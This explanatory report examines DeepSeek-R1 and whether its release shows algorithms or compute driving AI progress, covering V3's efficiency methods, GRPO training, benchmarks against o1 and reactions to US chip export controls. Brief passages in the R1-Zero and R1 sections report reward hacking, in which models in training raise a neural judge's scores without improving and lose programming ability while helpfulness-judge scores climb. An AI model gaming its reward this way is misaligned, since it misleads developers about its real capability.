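# The DeepSeek-R1 release as evidence on whether algorithms or computing power drive AI progress

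## Computing power, algorithms and chip controls before the release

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025, free for anyone to download. It is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Sheehan and Winter-Levy (2025), in *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money*, put it roughly on par with o1, the reasoning model that the American company OpenAI had announced four months earlier. DeepSeek built R1 under American export controls on advanced chips, and the reported training cost was under $6 million.

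Some observers concluded from the DeepSeek-R1 release that better algorithms can substitute for computing power. Others saw it as ordinary progress, or as further evidence that chips determine who leads. The disagreement matters beyond DeepSeek because export controls, data-centre budgets and many forecasts of AI progress rest on the assumption that computing power determines how fast AI advances.

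### Training compute and effective compute

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until its outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a standard language model, it is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. An H100, a leading Nvidia chip of the period, performs around 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, or 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> a year, according to *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI from the research institute Epoch AI. A training run of 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would therefore take a hundred of these chips a year at full speed, and longer in practice because chips never sustain that speed throughout. Inference compute is the number of operations a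 finished model uses to answer questions.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If last year's methods needed nine units of compute to reach some score and this year's need three, efficiency has tripled. The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading, because better training data also reduce the compute needed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* attributes much of the measured gain to data.

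Multiplying the two quantities gives effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year

Suppose a laboratory used 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in the base year. It now runs four times as many chips for the same length of time, and its methods are three times as efficient. Its effective compute is 4 × 3 = 12 times the old figure, so the new model should be as good as one that the old methods would have needed 12 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to produce. Hernandez and Brown used this reasoning in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) to ask how much compute it would have taken to scale up the methods of 2012 to match the models of 2018.

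The measure has two weaknesses. First, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out, it depends on how performance is measured. A method could cut the compute needed by a factor of three for predicting text and a factor of ten for mathematics. Second, a single multiplier assumes the same saving at every scale. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had a 6.3-fold advantage over the older LSTM design at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and a 26-fold advantage at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP. Part of what looks like better algorithms may thus come from having more compute.

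### Two views of what drives progress

On the compute-driven view, growth in computing power determines how fast the frontier (the most capable models at a given date) advances, while efficiency improves along a steady trend. On the algorithm-driven view, better methods can determine the speed of progress even when computing power is scarce or fixed.

Serious advocates of the view that computing power drives AI progress had accounted for efficiency gains years before R1. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, noted that training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They distinguished two effects of such gains. The access effect is that a given level of performance requires less investment over time, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that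 a given investment yields more performance, including for the largest spenders.

If a small laboratory has 1 unit of compute and a large one has 10, and efficiency triples twice for both, they end up with 9 and 90 units of effective compute. The small laboratory now has nearly what its rival started with, and it can reproduce the rival's old model for about a tenth of the original cost. The gap between them is still tenfold, so a cheaper model does not by itself refute the view that compute drives progress. As Pilz and colleagues spell out, this arithmetic assumes that both laboratories get the improvements and that performance has no ceiling. The follower catches up if performance is near a ceiling, and the gap widens if the leader keeps its best methods secret.

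A jump in efficiency well above the trend would count against the view. So would a laboratory short of chips that reached new capabilities first, or that kept level with its rivals while their compute multiplied. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues the opposite, presenting DeepSeek's methods as proof that efficiency "could substitute for raw compute". Because the paper relies heavily on the reported training cost, it illustrates the algorithm-driven view better than it tests it.

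The two views can also be written as equations. Cunningham and colleagues let C stand for capability, A for algorithmic efficiency and T for training compute. The conventional assumption is

C = A × T

With T stuck at 10, raising A from 10 to 1,000 raises C from 100 to 10,000. Ideas alone can carry progress as far as they go. The authors contrast this with a deliberately extreme alternative,

C = min(A, T) × T

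in which an improvement helps only while there is enough compute to exploit it. With T again at 10, capability reaches 100 when A reaches 10 and then stops, however good the algorithms become.

The main question is how much of algorithmic progress needs scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reproduce an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 by testing individual innovations in small models. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a factor of ten, and much of the remainder depended on scale. Cunningham and colleagues regard this as conclusive evidence against the first equation. They add an important caveat, which is that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because compute was growing, and might have looked for something else if compute had been frozen. Epoch AI is more cautious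 about the experiments, which stop at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP while the conclusions extend to 10<sup>23</sup>.

Some improvements do work at small scale. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models would keep improving if computing power were frozen. They divided innovations into compute-independent ones, which help at any scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large training runs. In their experiments on small models, a combination of compute-independent techniques reduced the computing power needed by up to a factor of 3.5. They class the transformer as compute-dependent, along with the mixture-of-experts design (a network that activates only a few of its parts for each token), which DeepSeek used.

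Researchers may need compute to discover even an innovation that works at any scale. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) stresses that researchers find better methods by running experiments, so a shortage of chips can slow A as well as T. If a laboratory finds an efficient method because it owned ten thousand chips on which to try inefficient ones, both sides can cite the result as evidence for their view.

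### Indicators and likelihood ratios

Nobody can directly observe whether algorithms or computing power drive AI progress, so people judge between the two views using indicators such as training costs, benchmark gaps and share prices. How much an indicator should change someone's mind depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if one view is right divided by its probability if the other is right.

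Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the neighbours are on holiday and an 80 per cent chance that they are at work. On a weekday morning, their car is gone. If the car is gone on 90 per cent of holiday mornings and 80 per cent of working mornings, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by this ratio gives odds of 1.1 to 4, which raises the probability of a holiday from 20 to 22 per cent. Suppose instead that three days of newspapers are lying on the doorstep, which happens in 60 per cent of holidays and 3 per cent of working weeks. The ratio is then 20, the odds become 20 to 4, and the probability rises to 83 per cent.

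Evidence that fits one explanation well is still weak if it fits the alternative nearly as well. How much R1's low cost shows therefore depends on how cheap the steady trend of falling costs would have made such a model anyway.

### Reasoning models before R1

Developers train a modern language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This stage had long used most of the training compute, and its results improve predictably as compute grows. Developers then train the model further to make it useful. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

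In September 2024 OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) described o1, a model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason through a chain of thought. On that year's AIME, a hard mathematics examination for American high-school students, the earlier GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the problems on average. o1 solved 74 per cent with one attempt at each, and 83 per cent when it took the most common answer among 64 attempts. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, o1 scored about 77 per cent and GPT-4o 51. OpenAI also reported that o1's accuracy rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think before answering.

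Advocates of either view could cite this as support. A change of method had produced a leap in capability that nobody had achieved with a larger pre-training run, but it had also created two new ways to improve capability with more compute. OpenAI did not publish how much compute it used, so outsiders could not tell how much of the improvement came from the method and how much from the compute.

o1 also made the older measures harder to use. Training compute leaves out the operations a model uses while it thinks, although within limits these can replace training: *GATE* assumes that ten to a hundred times more inference compute does the work of about ten times more training compute. And the standard estimate of the efficiency trend in January 2025, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, covered pre-training only. They found that the compute needed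 for a given performance halved about every eight months, and that growth in compute had nonetheless contributed more to progress than algorithms had.

### The American chip rules

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of chips that combined high arithmetic speed with fast connections to other chips. The rules covered Nvidia's A100 and its faster successor, the H100. Nvidia then designed the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, for the Chinese market. The H800 kept almost all of the H100's arithmetic speed, and Heim and Huang, writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk, judge that it performs similarly to the H100 for DeepSeek's workloads. According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), the Commerce Department recognised the mistake within a month but took until October 2023 to ban the H800.

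Nvidia's next compliant chip, the H20, was a much bigger step down for training, but it kept high memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves stored data to its arithmetic units. High bandwidth matters for generating long answers, which is most of what reasoning models do.

| Chip | What distinguishes it | Sale to China up to January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | The generation before the H100 | Legal until October 2022 |
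| H100 | Full speed in arithmetic and connections | Illegal from October 2022 |
| H800 | An H100 with slower connections between chips | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | Computing performance 6.7 times lower than the H100's, but high memory bandwidth | Still legal |

In December 2024 the US government added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the main strength of chips like the H20, but still allowed sales of the H20 itself. News of the plan had come out in July, and RAND expects that Chinese buyers stockpiled in the meantime. In January 2025 the government required chip manufacturers to check their customers more carefully, after reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had produced hundreds of thousands of restricted chip dies for Huawei. The AI diffusion framework, issued the same month, set terms for chip sales worldwide, partly to keep China from getting chips through smuggling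 or using them in Chinese-owned data centres abroad.

The dates matter because DeepSeek trained its models on H800s. Sheehan and Winter-Levy note that it acquired most of its training chips while the sale was still legal, and that the controls had little real effect before October 2023. DeepSeek therefore had far fewer chips than its American rivals, but not much worse ones. Heim and Huang add that controls work with a delay, since data centres built before a ban keep running after it. Heim also co-wrote the RAND commentary and the 2023 paper on access and performance effects, so the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it might seem, though the chronology does not depend on him.

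### DeepSeek and High-Flyer

Liang Wenfeng set up DeepSeek in 2023 with financing from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded. The fund, based in Hangzhou, China, uses machine learning to trade shares, and its earlier interest in AI left DeepSeek unusually well equipped. RAND credits DeepSeek with Asia's first cluster of 10,000 A100 chips, acquired before the restrictions. Liang said before the release that the company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips and had never been money. He also estimated that DeepSeek needed twice the computing power to match the best results elsewhere, and twice that again because it used data less efficiently. Liang was describing a shortfall in algorithmic efficiency, which came on top of the chip shortage, though Heim and Huang present the resulting factor of four as a compute disadvantage.

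## How DeepSeek built V3 and R1

DeepSeek dealt with its shortage of chips mainly by building a base model that does little arithmetic for its size. The company released this model, V3, in December 2024 and described it in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). R1 has the same architecture. DeepSeek made it by applying reinforcement learning to V3-Base, the version of V3 that had only been pre-trained. Epoch AI argues that building a strong, cheap and fast base model was most of the difficulty, and that DeepSeek had developed most of the ingredients gradually during 2024.

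### Mixture of experts

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them on any one token. Like other transformers, it passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which draws information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes the token by itself. In 58 of V3's 61 layers, 257 small networks called experts replace the single feed-forward network. One shared expert processes every token, and each token also goes to 8 of the other 256. By Epoch AI's count, the experts that aren't shared hold about 653 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters.

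To pick the eight, the layer gives each expert a score between 0 and 1. The score depends on how well the token's vector (the list of numbers that represents it inside the model) matches a vector belonging to the expert. The layer then adds up the results:

output = input + shared expert's result + g<sub>1</sub> × (first chosen expert's result) + … + g<sub>8</sub> × (eighth chosen expert's result)

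Each weight g is that expert's score divided by the sum of the eight chosen scores.

Only the active parameters count toward training compute. By the usual formula, 6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens comes to about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters on every token would have taken 18 times as much compute. This does not make V3 18 times as efficient, because a model that used all its parameters would presumably have performed better.

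Mixture-of-experts models can overuse a few experts, which overloads the chips that hold them while other chips sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven loads to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse at predicting text. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias, a number added to its score when the layer picks the eight highest-scoring experts. After every training step, the system lowers the bias of overloaded experts by 0.001 and raises that of underused ones by the same amount.

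Suppose expert A scores 0.62 for a token and expert B scores 0.61, and only one place is left. If A is overloaded and B is underused, six steps of bias adjustment bring A's score to 0.614 and B's to 0.616, so the token goes to B. The weight g still comes from the original score, so the bias affects which experts are chosen but not how their outputs are weighted. DeepSeek also kept a very small conventional penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

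### Multi-head latent attention

When V3 writes an answer, each new token depends on all the tokens before it. Every layer computes three vectors for each token, called a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the new token's query with all the earlier keys, then averages the earlier values, giving most weight to those whose keys match best. A model normally stores the keys and values to avoid recomputing them. The stored data grows with every token, so a reasoning model that writes very long answers needs a lot of memory.

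V3 runs 128 of these comparisons, or heads, in parallel, with 128 numbers in each key and each value. Standard attention would therefore store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. DeepSeek's method, multi-head latent attention, first compresses the token's vector h and then rebuilds the keys k and values v from the compressed version c:

c = W<sub>down</sub> h

k = W<sub>K</sub> c

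v = W<sub>V</sub> c

The W's are matrices that the model learns in training. The vector h has 7,168 numbers and c has 512. V3 stores only c and a separate key of 64 numbers that carries the token's position in the text. The total is 576 numbers instead of 32,768, a 57-fold reduction. For an answer of 32,768 tokens, with two bytes per number, the storage needed falls from about 131 gigabytes to 2.3.

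Few developers would have used standard attention, because variants that save memory by having several heads share keys and values were already common. Epoch AI notes that these variants lose some quality, whereas latent attention outperformed them in DeepSeek's experiments on its previous model, V2. Epoch AI is unsure how far to trust these experiments. Latent attention also needs more arithmetic during generation. In V3, attention requires about as much arithmetic as the rest of the network once the text reaches around 5,000 tokens, compared with around 50,000 in Meta's Llama 3 70B.

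### Multi-token prediction and 8-bit training

During pre-training, V3 predicted the next two tokens instead of one, using a small extra module with a single transformer layer for the second. DeepSeek added the error of this second prediction to the training objective, with a weight of 0.3 for the first 10 trillion tokens and 0.1 for the rest. This was meant to get more feedback from the same text, and perhaps to make the model prepare for later tokens. After training, the module can be dropped or used to draft tokens for the main model to check, which speeds up generation. DeepSeek used it this way when R1 produced millions of practice answers.

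DeepSeek also saved time by using less precise numbers. Developers had usually trained large models with numbers of 16 bits or more. V3 did most of its matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed and also saves memory. But an 8-bit format covers a narrow range. The standard remedy is to rescale a whole matrix until its largest value fits, but one very large value then pushes all the others towards zero, where rounding erases the differences between them. DeepSeek rescaled small groups separately, so that an extreme value affected only its own group. Each group was 128 values for the signals passing through the network and a block of 128 by 128 for the parameters.

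The H800 chip caused another difficulty, because it keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up the products of 8-bit numbers. In a preliminary test with sums of 4,096 terms, the error reached nearly 2 per cent. DeepSeek's code therefore moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 terms. It also kept sensitive components, such as attention and the choice of experts, in higher precision. DeepSeek checked the scheme on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens. Their training error stayed within 0.25 per cent of that of the 16-bit versions, which is good evidence that the scheme barely reduced quality.

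### Hiding the communication between chips

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips in nodes of eight. Chips within a node exchange data at 160 gigabytes a second over Nvidia's NVLink, and nodes exchange data at 50 gigabytes a second over a network called InfiniBand. Each layer's experts were spread over 64 chips in eight nodes, so tokens constantly had to move between chips. Epoch AI estimates that sending the tokens to their experts entirely over InfiniBand would have taken over 11 days. With the return trips and the backward pass, which computes how to correct the parameters, communication alone could easily have taken longer than the 55 days of the actual run.

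According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, communication between chips took roughly as long as computation. If the two had run one after the other, the chips would have been idle about half the time.

DeepSeek reduced the traffic by sending each token to at most four nodes. A token crosses InfiniBand once per node, and NVLink then carries it to the right chips within the node. A scheduling method called DualPipe overlaps most of the remaining traffic with computation. The model's layers are spread over 16 groups of chips, and small batches of text pass through the groups in sequence. DualPipe feeds in batches from both ends and pairs the forward pass of one batch with the backward pass of another, so that the chips compute on one batch while the other's data are in transit.

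DualPipe uses extra memory because it keeps two copies of the model's parameters, and DeepSeek reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication, leaving fewer for computation. Epoch AI estimates that, even with these measures, the chips achieved only about 23 per cent of their theoretical speed.

### General gains and workarounds

| Method | What it saves | Usefulness with unrestricted chips |
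|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts, balanced by a bias | Operations in training and use | Full |
| Multi-token prediction | Training text and operations | Full |
| Multi-head latent attention | Memory during generation | Full |
| 8-bit training | Time per operation, memory and traffic | Full on chips of the H100's generation |
| Four-node limit and DualPipe | Time spent waiting for data | Lower if links are faster |

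Only the techniques in the first two rows clearly raise algorithmic efficiency in the strict sense of capability per training operation. DualPipe and 8-bit training make a model cheaper to train by getting more operations out of each hour of chip time, but they leave the total number of operations about the same.

DualPipe and the limit on nodes come closest to being workarounds for the export controls, but only partly. The H800's handicap is its slower NVLink. Epoch AI puts the effective speed for one common operation at around 100 gigabytes a second, against 225 for the H100. But the worst bottleneck in training V3 was InfiniBand, which is separate networking equipment, so a company with H100s and the same network would have had much of the same problem. The slower NVLink made it worse, because DeepSeek's solution was to shift traffic from InfiniBand onto NVLink. The weak 8-bit addition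 is common to the whole chip generation, so it is unrelated to the controls.

Most of V3's methods would therefore have been worth using even without a chip shortage. DeepSeek published them, so a laboratory with ten times as many chips could adopt them and keep its lead. Pilz and colleagues described this as the performance effect.

### Group relative policy optimization

To turn V3-Base into a reasoning model, DeepSeek used a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which it had developed in earlier work. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, give the details. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, 16 in R1's case, and each answer i receives a reward r<sub>i</sub>. The method then calculates how much better or worse each answer is than the rest of its group, which is its advantage:

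A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes four answers to a mathematics problem and only the second is correct. The rewards are 0, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 = 1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the second answer more likely and those of the other three less likely. If three of the four had been correct, each correct answer would have had an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. Rare successes and rare failures thus have the largest effect. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, they receive the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question.

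The full method changes the model's parameters so as to maximise the average, over all answers in the group, of

min( p<sub>i</sub> A<sub>i</sub> , clip(p<sub>i</sub>, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A<sub>i</sub> ) − β D<sub>i</sub>

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the updated model would write answer i, divided by the probability under the model that wrote it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which stops a single lucky answer from changing the model too much. DeepSeek chose a loose limit of ε = 10 for the first round of R1's reinforcement learning, so the credit for a good answer stops growing only once the answer is 11 times as likely.

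The last term penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. In this term, D = x − log x − 1, where x is the answer's probability under the reference copy divided by its probability under the current model. D is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. DeepSeek kept the penalty weak, with β at 0.001, and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, so the model could still change a lot over the whole run.

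The usual alternative, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second model of about the same size to predict from a partly written answer how good the final result will be. The second model requires extra memory and computation, and the prediction is particularly hard when later steps in a long chain of thought may reverse earlier conclusions. In a test on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did much worse than GRPO with a common default setting but came close with careful tuning. GRPO's advantage is therefore mostly that it needs less memory and computation and is easier to use.

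### R1-Zero

DeepSeek first produced R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to V3-Base, without showing it any worked solutions by humans. The rewards came from simple rules. For mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the known one, and for programming, it ran the code against a set of tests. The model earned a second reward, with equal weight, for putting its reasoning and answer between the right markers. DeepSeek avoided using another neural network as a judge for these tasks because a model in training tends to find ways to raise such a judge's scores without getting better at the task.

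Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's average accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics examination rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of its answers to each problem raised this to 86.7 per cent. The answers also became much longer, although DeepSeek did not reward length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, with the use of "wait" rising sharply after step 8,000. Part of the late improvement came when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200. The method worked partly by having the model think for longer, which used more compute per answer.

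Guo and colleagues lean towards the view that much of this ability was already in V3-Base rather than created by reinforcement learning. V3-Base had been trained on large amounts of mathematics and code, including some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, and they conclude that such models have considerable potential for reasoning that training can bring out. To rule out that the base model had simply learned to reason from o1's answers, they repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that the Chinese company Alibaba had released a month before o1. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 per cent for the ordinary version tuned to follow instructions. This is far below R1-Zero's score, but it suggests that the method works without examples from an existing reasoning model.

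### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero did well on exams but was unpleasant to use. Its chain of thought was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese, and it was weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek built R1 in four further stages.

1. It collected thousands of examples of readable reasoning. R1-Zero generated solutions, a filter kept the correct ones, and human annotators and V3 rewrote them in a more natural style. DeepSeek then trained V3-Base to imitate these examples.
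2. It applied GRPO to the result, with an extra reward for staying in one language. Smaller-scale tests suggested that this reward slightly reduced performance on programming, which DeepSeek accepted for the sake of readability.
3. It used the improved model to write about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, added about 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other tasks, and trained V3-Base on all of them.
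4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning on a mixture of reasoning and general questions. For the general questions, reward models judged how helpful and harmless the answers were.

DeepSeek used the judges of helpfulness and harmlessness for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the fourth stage. When DeepSeek trained longer against the helpfulness judge in an experiment, the judge's scores kept rising while the model got worse at programming.

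| Stage | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | IF-Eval (following instructions) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (general answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After stage 1 | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After stage 2 | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After stage 3 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The four stages added only two points to R1-Zero's mathematics score, while the score for general answers more than tripled. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, R1-Zero scored 75.8 per cent, higher than R1's 71.5. The simple method of training a strong base model with automatic rewards had already produced nearly all of R1's performance in mathematics and science. R1 was much better at programming, with a rating of 2,029 on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, compared with R1-Zero's 1,444.

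### R1 against o1

DeepSeek compared R1 with the December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1. It took o1's scores from official reports because o1 was difficult to access from mainland China, so the two models may not have been tested under the same conditions.

| Test | What it covers | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 97.3 | 96.4 |
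| LiveCodeBench | Recent programming contest problems | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Codeforces (rating) | Programming contests | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| MMLU | Knowledge in 57 subjects | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SimpleQA | Little-known facts | 30.1 | 47.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real software problems | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 53.3 | 61.7 |

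R1 matched o1 in mathematics and contest programming, and trailed it on science questions and obscure facts. In software engineering, the two were level on SWE-bench Verified, but o1 was clearly ahead on Aider. R1 scored only 7 points higher than V3 on SWE-bench Verified and 4 points higher on Aider. DeepSeek attributed these small gains to having done little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks, because testing solutions to real software problems takes a long time and slows the training. R1 also could not use tools such as search engines or calculators.

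By Epoch AI's count, o1 beat R1 on six of the eleven results DeepSeek gave for both models. Epoch AI expected o1 to be somewhat better overall, because developers tend to publish the results that suit them. DeepSeek had also used AIME as its main test while developing the method, which could have inflated R1's score on it. The 2025 AIME is a fairer check because it took place after R1's training. R1 solved 75 per cent of it and o1 solved 80 per cent, a difference of less than one problem out of fifteen. Users voting in blind comparisons on the website Chatbot Arena put R1 in a tie for first place with o1 and a Google model, after an adjustment for style. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, judged R1 "still a notch below o1" in *On DeepSeek’s r1*. All of this evidence is consistent with o1 being slightly better than R1.

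### Large gains from little reinforcement learning

Preparing the training examples and running the reinforcement learning that turned V3-Base into R1 took about a twentieth of the chip time that V3 had needed. Before DeepSeek published its figure, Epoch AI had estimated that this stage took about a fifth as much computing as pre-training. By either figure, R1's large improvement in mathematics required little additional computing.

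The low figure depends on the base model. GRPO needs at least one correct answer in a group before it can reward anything. V3-Base's starting average on AIME was 15.6 per cent. A model that solves a problem at that rate has a 93 per cent chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. At a rate of 1 per cent, the chance is only 15 per cent, so most of the computation is wasted.

DeepSeek's history fits this explanation. Its first attempts, with a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts, brought no real improvement on AIME, and the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The recipe then showed promise on a model of about 30 billion parameters, trained on DeepSeek's older A100 chips, which gave the company the confidence to move up to V3. The later success with Qwen2-Math-7B means that size cannot be the only factor. A small model that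 specialises in mathematics may start with enough correct answers to learn from.

In another experiment, Guo and colleagues compared two ways of improving a 32-billion-parameter model. More than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning brought its score on AIME 2024 to 47.0 per cent. Training it to imitate R1's answers instead brought the score to 72.6 per cent. Imitation took less computing power, but it required someone to have trained R1 first.

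Reinforcement learning used a small share of the total compute, so laboratories could at first make rapid gains by scaling it up without using much more compute overall. This kind of training was new in January 2025, and OpenAI had reported that o1 kept improving with more of it. Suppose pre-training uses 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning uses 5. Ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total from 105 to 150, an increase of 43 per cent. Another tenfold increase raises the total to 600, four times as much, so compute soon becomes the main constraint again if a laboratory continues in this way.

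On this argument, R1 appeared when developers had only begun to scale up reinforcement learning, so its low cost is weak evidence about the cost of later reasoning models. The argument is plausible, but in January 2025 it was an extrapolation from o1, whose compute was unknown, and from one full-scale recipe at DeepSeek. Supporters of the algorithm-driven view can also reply that researchers may keep finding new methods that are cheap at first. Guo and colleagues suggest that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

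### The release

DeepSeek (2025) announced R1 in *DeepSeek-R1 Release* on 20 January 2025, describing it as on par with o1. It published the weights (the model's parameters) under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model, and it explicitly allowed others to train their own models on R1's outputs. It also released six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, made by training existing open models on R1's answers. R1 itself took a lot of hardware to run, such as the 16 H800s in DeepSeek's own example.

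People without such hardware could try R1 on DeepSeek's website, where they could read its whole chain of thought. OpenAI kept o1's chain of thought secret. Epoch AI thinks R1's third stage shows a commercial reason for this secrecy. In that stage, a fairly small amount of training on written-out reasoning was enough to turn a base model into a competent reasoner.

Developers could also pay to use R1 over the internet, for $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. VentureBeat gave the prices of OpenAI's o1 as $15 and $60, about 27 times as much. On a set of problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem. That much output cost about 2 cents at DeepSeek's price and would have cost 53 cents at OpenAI's.

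These prices are a poor guide to the two models' efficiency. Epoch AI attributes most of the difference to profit margins, which it thought were large at OpenAI and very small at DeepSeek. It does not rule out that R1 was also somewhat cheaper to run.

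## What observers concluded, and the futures they expected

Within about two weeks of R1's release, commentators had drawn four conclusions from it. Some held that better algorithms can replace chips, so the export controls had failed or even backfired. Others saw R1 as an expected step in a long decline in costs. Defenders of the controls argued that chips still limited DeepSeek and that the rules needed more time to work. Others pointed out that DeepSeek had reproduced something OpenAI had already shown to be possible, and that reproducing a result is cheaper than achieving it first. Several people held two or three of these views at once.

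### Better algorithms can replace chips

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may have sped up Chinese progress by giving engineers a reason to be efficient. American companies assumed that more computing power is always better, and a company with plenty of it has little reason to use it carefully. Chinese engineers could not simply add more of the best chips, so they looked for more efficient ways to train models. The effect could grow, because once China makes leading chips of its own, it will have both the hardware and the efficient methods.

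The Diplomat's *China's DeepSeek Is America's AI Sputnik Moment* goes further and claims that better algorithms "can overcome scaling laws", the regular relationships between compute and performance that had justified ever larger training runs. It concludes that no laboratory can keep a lasting technological lead. Zhang (2025), in *DeepSeek Represents a Challenge to US Tech Oligopolies*, also thought the restrictions had encouraged the innovation they were supposed to hold back. Eichengreen (2025), in *Questionable Effectiveness of US Export Controls*, thought faster development within China was a more serious threat than the country's retaliatory controls on rare earths.

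Sheehan thought DeepSeek's efficiency was probably a side effect of the controls. In the same interview, Winter-Levy said the company could almost certainly achieve far more with more chips. These views are compatible, because scarcity could have made DeepSeek more inventive even if its methods cannot replace computing power.

RAND doubts that a shortage of chips helps on balance. If it did, start-ups with few chips should lead the field, but the leaders have each spent over $500 million on AI chips. This comparison is weakened by the fact that DeepSeek had 10,000 A100s, unlike an ordinary start-up. The Brookings argument concerns how a laboratory with that many chips responds when it cannot easily buy more. A better objection to it is that most of V3's methods would have been worth using even without a shortage.

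Brookings receives unrestricted donations from Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, and says the donations do not influence its findings. These companies compete with Chinese laboratories, so it is not obvious that they would want looser controls. Nvidia had a clearer interest in looser controls. According to Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk, its position was that every chip it cannot sell in China creates demand for Huawei's.

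### An expected point on a falling cost curve

Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, an American AI company that competes with DeepSeek. His essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* starts from the observation that developers constantly find ways to get the same result for less money. He calls such a saving a compute multiplier. With a multiplier of 2, a result that used to cost $10 million costs $5 million. He says every leading company regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes one of about 2, and very occasionally one of about 10.

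Amodei guessed that the cost of a given performance was falling about fourfold a year, which made V3 "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". In his view, the new development was that a Chinese company had been the first to reach that point. He found R1 less interesting than V3. He called the cheap early stage of reinforcement learning a temporary "crossover point" and expected it to pass quickly as companies raised their spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond.

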